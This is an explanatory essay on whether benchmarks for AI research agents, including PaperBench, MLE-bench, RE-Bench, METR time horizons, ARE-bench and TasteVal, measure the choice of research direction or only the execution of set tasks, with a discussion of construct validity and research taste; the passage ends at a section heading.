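# Do benchmarks for AI research agents measure the choice of research direction or only the execution of tasks?

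## What it means to set the direction of research

A research agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does research over many steps, which include reading papers, writing code, running experiments and reporting the results. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The software around the model, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, lets it use a computer, search the web and consult other models within a budget of time and money. For example, in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a commercial coding agent on a laptop a long instruction document and twelve hours to produce a draft paper.

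AI companies already rely on agents for much of their own work. As of May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to *When AI builds itself*, the company's essay on the automation of AI development. People have mostly kept the choice of what to work on. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the use of agents inside four leading developers and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) takes this finding as its starting point for testing agents' judgment. It is hard to tell from agents' published scores whether they could take over the choice of what to work on, because most of the scores come from tests in which a person has already made that choice.

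Most of these tests are benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for an ability of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric counts the answers that exactly match the correct ones.

Research agents rarely produce a single answer, so designers often score their output by running it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The score is the speed-up over the starting code. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026.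 A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Nobody has to read the code to compute the score, so the test takes little work to run and repeat. But somebody at the company decided that this code was worth speeding up, and the score doesn't measure whether that was a good decision.

### The decisions in a research project

Suppose a new training method improves large language models but makes small ones worse. Anyone who studies this makes decisions at six levels. The first and broadest is the field or agenda, which here means working on training methods rather than data or hardware. The second is the question, in this case why the method fails below a certain size. The third is the approach, which might be to compare two possible explanations, that small models lack the capacity to benefit or that the method's settings suit only large ones. The fourth is the specific experiment,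 such as training models of five sizes with the settings retuned for each. The fifth is how to interpret the results, since a gap that narrows after retuning could mean several things. The sixth is whether to continue, change course or stop, which the researcher decides throughout the work and which can reopen any of the other decisions.

Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate, and when to drop or replace them, without a given goal that already settles the choice. Task execution means reaching a goal that someone else has specified, including making the technical choices along the way. Steering means setting direction throughout a project, which includes checking, redirecting and stopping work. These definitions depend on who makes the decision, not on how difficult the work is. Choosing a dull question for a weekend project is therefore direction-setting, while even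 an ingenious 52-fold speed-up is execution if someone else set the goal.

Anthropic describes a similar ladder in its employees' careers. A newcomer fixes an export button that someone has reported broken, a more experienced engineer finds out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. One of the company's experiments falls in the middle of this ladder. Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between a performance floor and ceiling, compared with about 23% that two human researchers had recovered in a week.

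A benchmark task can be labelled open-ended even though someone decided what would count as success before the agent began. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 82 tasks of its benchmark by how much scope the agent has, from following established workflows (32% of tasks) to open-ended problems that call for "the ability to define problems autonomously" (13%). Yet every task, including the open-ended ones, comes with an instruction file, a reference solution and a test script that determines whether the agent succeeded. Psychologists who study creativity have had a related difficulty with the term "problem finding". *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy* (2019) divides it into five processes, partly by how well-defined the problem already is, which makes problem finding a matter of degree.

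The same holds for setting direction, because almost any instruction narrows the choice. Fujimura distinguishes between setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it and selecting which outputs to report, and tried to leave the choice of question to the agent. Over 13 development runs, a sentence or two about the area coincided with large shifts in what the agent proposed to study. When the instructions named future autonomous research agents as the readers, one model wrote 16 of its 19 candidate questions about the behaviour of language models or about research practice. Another model wrote four such questions before Fujimura changed the readers to researchers and practitioners in computer science. After the change it wrote none, and 11 of its 15 questions concerned computer systems. When Fujimura then removed the restriction to computer science and added one sentence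 suggesting societal problems and open data, 14 of 15 questions concerned societal problems.

Giving the agent fewer instructions did not produce a neutral result either. When the instructions specified no research area or selection procedure, the agent listed two candidate questions, chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours allowed. In a later run, 7 of 15 candidates dealt with compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, which matched the kinds of limit the instructions had placed on the run. Other parts of the set-up changed between runs, so these were not controlled comparisons. Still, they make it likely that a test that lets an agent choose "any question" partly measures the effect of how the instructions are worded.

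### One topic, four tasks

The training method that fails on small models could reach an agent in four forms.

The first is a replication. The agent receives the paper that reported the failure and must reproduce its results. The score is the share of results that match. The agent decides how to write the code, fill in details the paper omits and track down mismatches.

Alternatively, the designers could turn the topic into a task of raising a metric. The agent has a fixed amount of computing time to make a small model, trained with the method, score as high as possible on a specified test. It now chooses its own approach and experiments, and it can abandon an approach that does not work. But the task no longer requires it to answer the original question. An agent could raise the score by cleaning the training data without learning why the method fails.

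The open-ended version of the task is to find out why the method fails on small models and write a paper about it. No number defines success, so the agent has to decide what counts as failing, which explanations to test, what evidence would settle the matter and when it has enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that fixed metrics leave out these decisions, because an agent cannot choose its candidate hypotheses, or recognise that it should start over, through small improvements to a score.

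Finally, the agent could receive a budget to study whatever it thinks is worthwhile. It might study the training method, or it might decide that small models are not worth the effort and choose another topic.

| Decision | Replication | Metric to raise | Open question | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field or agenda | Designers | Designers | Designers | Agent, within any area the instructions name |
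| Question | Designers | Designers | Designers, though the agent can sharpen it | Agent |
| Approach | Original paper | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Experiments | Original paper, with gaps for the agent to fill | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Interpretation | Agent: do the results match? | Agent: what should it try next? | Agent: what explains the failure? | Agent: what did it find, and does it matter? |
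| Continue, change or stop | Agent: when to stop debugging | Agent: when to drop an approach | Agent: when to drop an explanation or call the answer sufficient | Agent: also when to drop the question |

An agent sets the whole direction of its research only when it is free to choose the question. An agent given an open question still sets part of the direction. For example, if it is asked why a method fails and narrows this to whether the method's settings suit only large models, it has chosen a question within the one it received. That smaller choice can determine whether the project makes progress.

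### What researchers mean by taste

Researchers call skill at such choices research taste, and they differ over how much the term covers. Much of the background comes from *You and Your Research* (1986), a talk by the mathematician Richard Hamming that drew on his thirty years at Bell Laboratories. Hamming argued that scientists who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work. For him, a problem's importance depended on whether anyone had a reasonable way to attack it, not on the size of its consequences. He therefore excluded time travel, teleportation and antigravity, though solving them would bring a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He said that great scientists keep some 10 to 20 important problems in mind and wait for a way to attack them.

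Hamming also described setting direction in the middle of an assigned job. He was using an early digital computer to run a military calculation of a kind that the best analog machines could not do, and a crude method was already producing the answers. He then saw a better problem in the job, which was to show beyond question that a digital machine could beat analog computers on their own ground. The reworked method was elegant enough to carry his name for years. The numerical results were no different, so a metric that checked only the numbers would have given the routine version and the important one the same score.

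Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, defines research taste narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Taste is slow to learn, Olah explains, because finding out whether an idea was good often takes months of work, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Olah suggests having a mentor rate ideas from 1 to 10 as a quick but noisy substitute. The definition in a podcast interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, is a little wider. It includes choosing good approaches as well as good problems, and treats technique, or execution, as the counterpart of taste.

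Some researchers use "taste" more broadly, for every open-ended judgment in a project, such as which odd result to follow up or which experiment would give a clear answer. Strategic taste is judgment about which problem to work on, and tactical taste is judgment about how to attack it. In the running example, a researcher would use strategic taste to decide whether the failure on small models deserves a project, and tactical taste to decide to retune the settings before blaming the models' capacity. By Hamming's criterion, a problem is important only when somebody has an attack on it, so choosing problems well requires some idea of how the work would go. This makes the two kinds of taste hard to separate fully.

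Recent tests of AI systems draw on different parts of this range. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but measures only the experimental part, on problems that Jaffe and Sherburn set. Kanke defines taste as judging, before the outcomes are known, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The timing matters because good choices look obvious in hindsight. Anthropic extends the term to include deciding which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

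*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) uses "taste" in a different sense. It contains instructions for an agent to adopt a distinct preference, modelled on a leading scientist's outlook, and to keep it after a failed experiment. The reasoning is that varied tastes let a research community pursue several directions in depth at once. Taste in this sense is a disposition, and an agent could have a strong one and still be wrong. For judging a benchmark, it is more useful to define taste as judgment, made before the results are known, about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, because that judgment can be right or wrong. Experimental taste is the part of this judgment used to choose and interpret experiments for a problem someone else has set.

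### Construct validity and the worthless question

A benchmark can be named after an ability without measuring it. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presenting them offered evidence of construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities.

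Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcome. Correlation between the two is not enough. Scores on a coding test might rise alongside skill at choosing research questions if newer models are better at both, but the test would still measure only coding.

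Under the standard, one can check a benchmark for research agents by asking whether an agent's score would fall if the agent did equally good work on a worthless question. If it would not, the question's value does not affect the score, and the score cannot measure how well the agent chooses questions.

Suppose everyone has permanently abandoned the training method. The replication score would not change, because the results would match or fail to match as before. The metric would not change either. An agent that pointed out that the method was obsolete and proposed a better use of the budget would have chosen a good direction, but it would score nothing on either task. With the open question, an expert grader might mark the paper down as insignificant, but the fault would lie mostly with whoever picked the topic. If the agent picked the topic, its score would depend on how that choice is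 judged. A worthless question could lower a score based on experts' preferences, later citation rates, or the realized results of the work, but none of these is certain to expose it. A reviewer who rewards clear writing and complete experiments may pass a polished study of a method that nobody uses.

A score may also fall for the wrong reason. Graders who follow fashion will mark down an unfashionable question that later proves important, so passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for a test of direction-setting. Failing it does not make a benchmark bad. Anthropic offers its speed-up test as evidence that Claude is good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set, and the worth of the goal is irrelevant to that claim. The check applies to claims about what a benchmark measures, and it can give different answers at different levels of decision. In the benchmark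 that Jaffe and Sherburn built, pointless experiments use up a limited computing budget and so tend to lower the score, whereas a pointless problem would not affect it.

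## Benchmarks that fix the goal: replication, engineering contests and timed problems

Among the benchmarks that fix the goal, those that ask an agent to repeat finished research leave it the least to decide.

### Replicating a finished paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a replication test built at OpenAI from 20 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had selected for prominent presentation. The agent receives one paper and a list of clarifications from its authors. It must write all the code itself, without looking at the authors' code, and submit a script that runs the experiments. The testers run this script on a clean computer to distinguish results the experiments produce from numbers the agent merely wrote into its files.

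A language model grades the outcome against a rubric that the agent never sees. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The rubrics break the contributions of the 20 papers down into 8,316 small requirements, each of which a submission either meets or fails. Each requirement concerns whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The writers also weighted each branch of the rubric by importance. If an agent fully replicates a contribution with a weight of 3 and half replicates another with a weight of 1, it scores (3 × 100% + 1 × 50%) / 4 = 87.5%.

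Besides making the coding decisions that any replication involves, the agent chooses what to work on first. This takes some judgment, because it must infer from the paper which results are likely to carry the most weight. But it is guessing what other people thought was important in a study that is already complete.

In 2025 the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% on PaperBench. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, and OpenAI's o1 model reached 26.6%. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, and Alibaba's Qwen team has since reported 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites the Qwen figure as an example of a high score that leaves much untested.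 Code that earns full marks on Code-Dev may still fail to run, or may run without producing the paper's results. In the 2025 data, o1's scores on the two versions correlated only weakly (r = 0.48).

The older CORE-Bench leaves the agent even less to decide than PaperBench does, because it tests whether the agent can use existing research code rather than write it from scratch. The agent has to get the code working and report the results, and the grader checks its answers. It chooses little beyond how to install the software and repair whatever is broken.

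Neither score depends on whether the research was worth repeating. Part of the PaperBench score depends on matching particular results from the paper, so an agent that correctly showed that one of those results does not hold would lose the points for it. A researcher deciding what to do next might learn more from that finding than from a successful replication.

### Contests and timed problems

*MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark of machine-learning engineering, gives an agent more freedom. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisations post data and a prediction problem and people compete to make the most accurate predictions. The agent receives the competition's description and data. It chooses the type of model and how to transform the data, and it can check its progress on examples it has set aside. It then submits predictions for cases whose answers it cannot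 see. The grader scores the submission with the competition's own metric and compares the score with the human leaderboard to determine whether it would have won a medal. When OpenAI published the benchmark, its o1-preview model earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of how developers train agents, lists PaperBench under science and research and MLE-bench under engineering. The labels could be swapped if they were based on how many decisions are left to the agent, because an MLE-bench agent has to find a method, while a PaperBench agent follows one someone else laid out.

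Agents' scores on MLE-bench also don't depend on whether a question is still worth answering. The benchmark's competitions ended years ago and their hosts already have the winning entries, so in most cases nobody needs another set of predictions. The scores still mean what they would have meant while the prizes were on offer.

METR's *RE-Bench* adds a time limit and a direct comparison with people. It has seven machine-learning engineering problems, each with a score to raise. METR collected 71 attempts by 61 human experts, who had eight hours each. In 82% of attempts the expert scored above zero, and in 24% the expert matched or beat a strong solution that the designers had prepared.

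METR gave agents a total time budget for each problem, which they could use for one long attempt or several short ones, and counted only the best attempt. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts made better use of extra time, narrowly leading at eight hours and scoring twice as high as the best agent at 32. These results are from 2024, and METR has since included RE-Bench's problems in the larger collection it uses to calculate time horizons.

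Counting only the best attempt is reasonable when a score identifies it. An agent that makes ten attempts at a faster program can time them all and keep the fastest. A researcher choosing among ten questions has no such score to rank them by, and usually cannot pursue all ten to see which is best. Some of the agents' early advantage in RE-Bench therefore came from making many attempts and keeping the best, which requires a fixed metric.

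In November 2026, Xuan's *REE* applied a similar format to science more widely. The Research Entrance Exam (REE) has 100 problems from 23 domains in five broad areas. The agent starts with a program that already solves the problem and has up to 12 hours to improve it. It decides what to change, runs experiments and submits a final version, which the testers evaluate on hidden tests (EconoTimes, *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*, 2026). The score compares the agent's program, on a common scale, with an established expert solution that Xuan evaluated under comparable conditions.

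Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. Both did so in all five areas, and on average they passed the expert solution within the first two hours. Two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, beat it on some problems. The problems come from active research, so these results are strong evidence that agents can do more than follow recipes. Still, Xuan found that the agents' best solutions mostly tailored established methods to the problem or combined several of them. Much human research works the same way, and it involves a choice of approach, because researchers must know their field's methods and judge which ones suit the problem.

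The problems are open-ended, as Xuan says, in that nobody knows the best possible solution, but the goal is still fixed. Domain experts reviewed every problem before it entered the benchmark, so people had already decided which ones were worth 12 hours of an agent's time. Claude Opus 5.5 could also have scored 86% on 100 pointless problems of the same difficulty, so its score does not measure whether it can choose worthwhile problems.

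### How METR computes a time horizon

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, so METR puts its tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

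Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as possible and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. METR then has the agent attempt each task six times and records how often it succeeds.

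The last step is to fit a curve through the results. The curve is logistic, and as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for some agent is h = 4 hours and b = 1. Each doubling of task length then halves the odds of success:

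| Time a skilled person needs | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's predicted chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The agent's 50% time horizon is four hours, and its 80% time horizon is one hour. The curve is an average over tasks, and results on a single task can be far from it. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

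METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold each year, so in a year the four-hour agent in the example would be succeeded by one with a horizon of about 40 hours. METR originally found a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over a threefold increase each year.

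The pace of improvement is better established than the time horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

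Long tasks cause most of the difficulty because paying people to complete them is expensive. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. A few weeks later it put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the exact figure literally but concluded that progress had exceeded a forecast made less than two months earlier. METR has since added longer tasks.

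### What task length captures

Time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Time horizon also does not measure the amount of work, since METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task in METR's collection is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can keep track of a chain of dependent steps, which anyone who steers a project also has to do.

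A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

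The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. METR compares these people to a new employee or a freelance contractor, who would take longer than somebody familiar with the project. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can usually check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when a person judges the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, on which models remained weaker than at coding.

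Measuring tasks by how long they take also makes it hard to account for the choice of research direction. A researcher might choose between two projects over lunch and then spend a year on one of them. The quality of that choice has almost nothing to do with how long it took, so it has no obvious place on a scale of task length. As with the benchmarks that supply the tasks, the value of the goal doesn't affect the result. If METR replaced each task with an equally difficult one that nobody needed, every model's time horizon would stay the same.

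### The choices that remain

These tests still require decisions that researchers make every day and must make well to be good at research. An agent with 12 hours to improve a program has to judge what is limiting the program's performance. It has to decide whether to spend an hour on a quick check before committing to a long run, and whether a disappointing result means that the idea is wrong or that the code has a bug. If an approach stalls after five hours, the agent must choose between repairing it and trying another in the time left.

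Some evidence suggests that such choices affect scores. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes an agent for Kaggle-style problems that uses a "Problem State" to direct its search towards the bottlenecks it has diagnosed. On the five hardest tasks, the paper tracked how many of the techniques from winning human solutions each agent found. Agents that found more of them generally produced better solutions. The agent with the Problem State found more than an otherwise similar agent without it. It also did better when both had found the same share, which suggests that it was choosing techniques that suited the problem. It sometimes dropped a technique after a test contradicted the hypothesis behind it. The evidence is limited because it covers only five tasks and the agent was choosing among techniques that had already won competitions.

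Of the six levels of decision, MLE-bench, RE-Bench and REE cover all those below the choice of question, except that the agent can abandon an approach but not the goal. PaperBench and CORE-Bench cover less, because the paper or its code supplies the approach and most of the experiments.

Fast feedback weakens the case for counting this as steering. In a contest, the agent can try an idea, check the score and drop the idea within minutes. As Olah pointed out, it often takes months to learn whether a choice between problems was a good one. An agent that is good at dropping approaches when its score stops rising may not be good at deciding when to abandon a question that has no score.

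A final score also combines the choice of approach with its execution. An agent may win because it picked the right approach first, or because it codes fast enough to try six wrong ones and still have time for the right one. Either could explain how Claude Opus 5.5 passes an expert solution within two hours. The experts' advantage over long periods in RE-Bench could likewise come from choosing better directions or from making fewer mistakes in long pieces of work.

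### Keeping to a researcher's decisions

Lin and colleagues built ARE-bench to test whether agents can do one step of a project that is already under way, since real projects rarely begin with a clean description and an empty folder. They recruited researchers, collected records of their sessions with AI agents and cut each record at a point where the researcher had just made a request. The agent being tested receives that request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the project's files as they stood at that point, including outdated drafts and leftovers from failed attempts. The 75 tasks range from surveying literature to writing.

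Lin and colleagues wrote a hidden checklist for each task, averaging about 16 items, and counted a task as passed only if the agent met every item. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 66.2% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.9%, and the other five models stayed below 40%. With partial credit, the models' scores were much closer, ranging from 80% to 93% of items. Most failed attempts missed only one or two items, but a single mistake can spoil a step that later work depends on.

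Many of the mistakes came from ignoring what had already been decided in the project. When Lin and colleagues checked only the explicit request and general professional standards, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each passed about 69% of tasks. Adding requirements from earlier instructions and the project's files lowered the pass rates for the same work to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4% respectively, a spread of more than 11 points.

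In one example of this failure, a researcher wanted an agent to repair code that trained a model called CylindFormer. In two attempts, the agent got training to run again, with the model learning at each step. One attempt met all 20 items on the checklist. The other met 16, because the agent had departed from the method in the project's reference paper by changing how the code handled coordinates, labelled overlaps and calculated errors. A researcher who missed such changes could end up with results from a different experiment.

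The checklist rewards keeping to the reference method. An agent that correctly judged the method unpromising and switched to a better one would fail the task. ARE-bench thus measures how well an agent follows a researcher's decisions, and its score does not depend on whether the project is worthwhile.

This applies even to the Design stage of ARE-bench, the part that sounds closest to setting direction. Lin and colleagues sort the checklist items by stage of research, and models passed 59% of Design tasks on average, against 86% for preparing data and software. In one failed design, GLM-5.3-Flash planned a comparison between methods but gave no workable rules for giving each method equal computation, so nobody could have told whether a better result came from the method or from the extra computation. The failure shows a real weakness in experimental judgment, but the researcher had already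 decided the purpose of the comparison.

The records also give an idea of how much direction people supply. On average, the researcher had sent 36 messages before the test begins, and about 10 earlier requests were still in force. In those messages the researcher had set aims, chosen methods and revised requirements, and the agent under test receives the outcome as a summary. An agent that cannot respect such a summary could hardly keep its own project on course for weeks, so a low score is a bad sign for its ability to direct research. A high score would show that the agent can be trusted with the next step once somebody has chosen it.

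## Choosing experiments for a problem someone else has set

Jaffe and Sherburn released TasteVal in October 2026. Unlike the timed problems, it separates the choice of experiments from the coding by giving the two jobs to different agents.

### How TasteVal separates choice from coding

The model under test plays the Researcher. It reads the task, looks at the data, searches the web and describes an experiment in words, but it may not write or run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, executes the experiment by writing the code, running it on a single H100 (a processor widely used to train AI models) and reporting the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 plays the Coder in every run and is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

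The separation would fail if either side could do the other's job. One monitoring model therefore rejects any experiment description that specifies code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Another sends back the Coder's reports if they contain advice or interpretation.

The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can have seen a solution, but they describe one they left out of the benchmark. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (fragments of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score measures how well that model predicts unseen text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only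 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu text would be repeated until it appeared between four and five times. The Researcher has to decide whether that much repetition helps, how to tell good pages from spam, and which of these questions to test first.

Each run has a budget of 40 hours of H100 time and a wall-clock limit of 120 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time, and time spent thinking between experiments does not count towards the 40 hours. It receives a validation score after each submission. Its final result comes from a separate test set, whose scores it never receives.

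For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours. The experts then directed the same Coder within the same budgets, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and to beat the baseline, the average of those attempts has to be better than the best expert attempt.

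### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The compute multiplier measures how quickly the model reaches a given score:

compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needs to reach the score) / (GPU hours the model needs to reach it)

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after the full 40 hours, and the model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The compute multiplier is then 40/20 = 2x. If the model instead needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25x.

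The performance multiplier ignores time and compares the final results. It puts scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution, made with no skill at all, gets 0 and the expert's final result gets 1:

performance multiplier = (model's score − weak score) / (expert's score − weak score)

In the first example above, the model's performance multiplier is 1.5/1 = 1.5x.

Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste as a compute multiplier, so a researcher with twice the taste reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware. Forecasters can therefore treat taste as extra computing time in their calculations. But the multiplier is less informative for models far from the expert's level. For example, if a model never matches the expert's first attempt, the comparison cannot show how far short it fell. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare older models with GPT-4 and the newest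 ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale.

### Faster progress in speed than in results

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best expert attempt | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first of the 20 models that Jaffe and Sherburn evaluated, with a compute multiplier of 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's figure. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0),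 compared with every 14.0 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled only every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8) over the whole period.

The two trends are compatible because of diminishing returns. Late in a run, a slightly better result takes many more hours. Suppose that each doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to a Researcher's score, and that the expert finishes at 1. A model that is twice as efficient as the expert reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1. A model that is four times as efficient reaches 1 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.2. The compute multiplier doubles from 2x to 4x, but the performance multiplier rises by less than 10%. The real results are similar. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier rose by about 60%.

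So the three-month doubling does not mean that models' solutions are becoming twice as good every three months. It mainly benefits a laboratory that is short of computing time and already has problems like these to solve. It is less clear whether the quality of the solutions has also begun to improve faster. The data show a possible change at the same date, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and eight tasks may be too few to detect one.

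### Is this taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal leaves out significant aspects of taste, including picking problems. They also chose tasks with quick, reliable feedback, and scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes. The name "TasteVal" is broader than what the benchmark measures, and a reader who hears that Claude Opus 5.5 has 2.3 times the taste of an expert could easily think that the model is better than the expert at deciding what to study.

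Even for the experimental part, efficiency with computing time may not be the same thing as taste. A model that has read the whole machine-learning literature may reach a good score early by remembering a recipe that the expert has to rediscover. To check how original the solutions were, Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to sort 540 final solutions into four classes, according to whether they followed an existing recipe, combined published components, changed a component's structure or contained something new. None of the solutions contained anything new, and neither did about 1,600 individual experiments from the most efficient runs. Most solutions with a multiplier below 0.5x followed a recipe, while most of those above it combined published components.

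The human experts did not invent new methods either. Of their final solutions, 72% were combinations, 20% followed a recipe and 8% altered a component. The models therefore outperformed the experts at the same kind of work, and knowing which published methods fit a problem is a large part of what people mean by experimental judgment. But the result offers no evidence about problems where published methods fail, which is where a researcher might most need taste.

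Another objection is that TasteVal, like RE-Bench, measures skill at raising a metric, although in TasteVal someone else writes the code. The Researcher submits a solution, sees its validation score and tries again. Researchers at the frontier often have no such score and must work out what counts as progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn partly answer this by rewriting four of the tasks to hide the score, its formula and the validation data from the Researcher, though not the fact that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14x to 0.057x. In almost every run the models built their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0 often made these from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

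With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores. Still, the best estimate is that a model loses about half of its efficiency when the metric is hidden, so its skill does not depend entirely on seeing a score. A narrower version of the objection still applies, because even in the rewritten tasks somebody had described the aim and decided how to score it. The Researcher had to find a way to measure progress towards that aim, but it could not replace the aim with a better one.

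### Noise, stopping and thinking time

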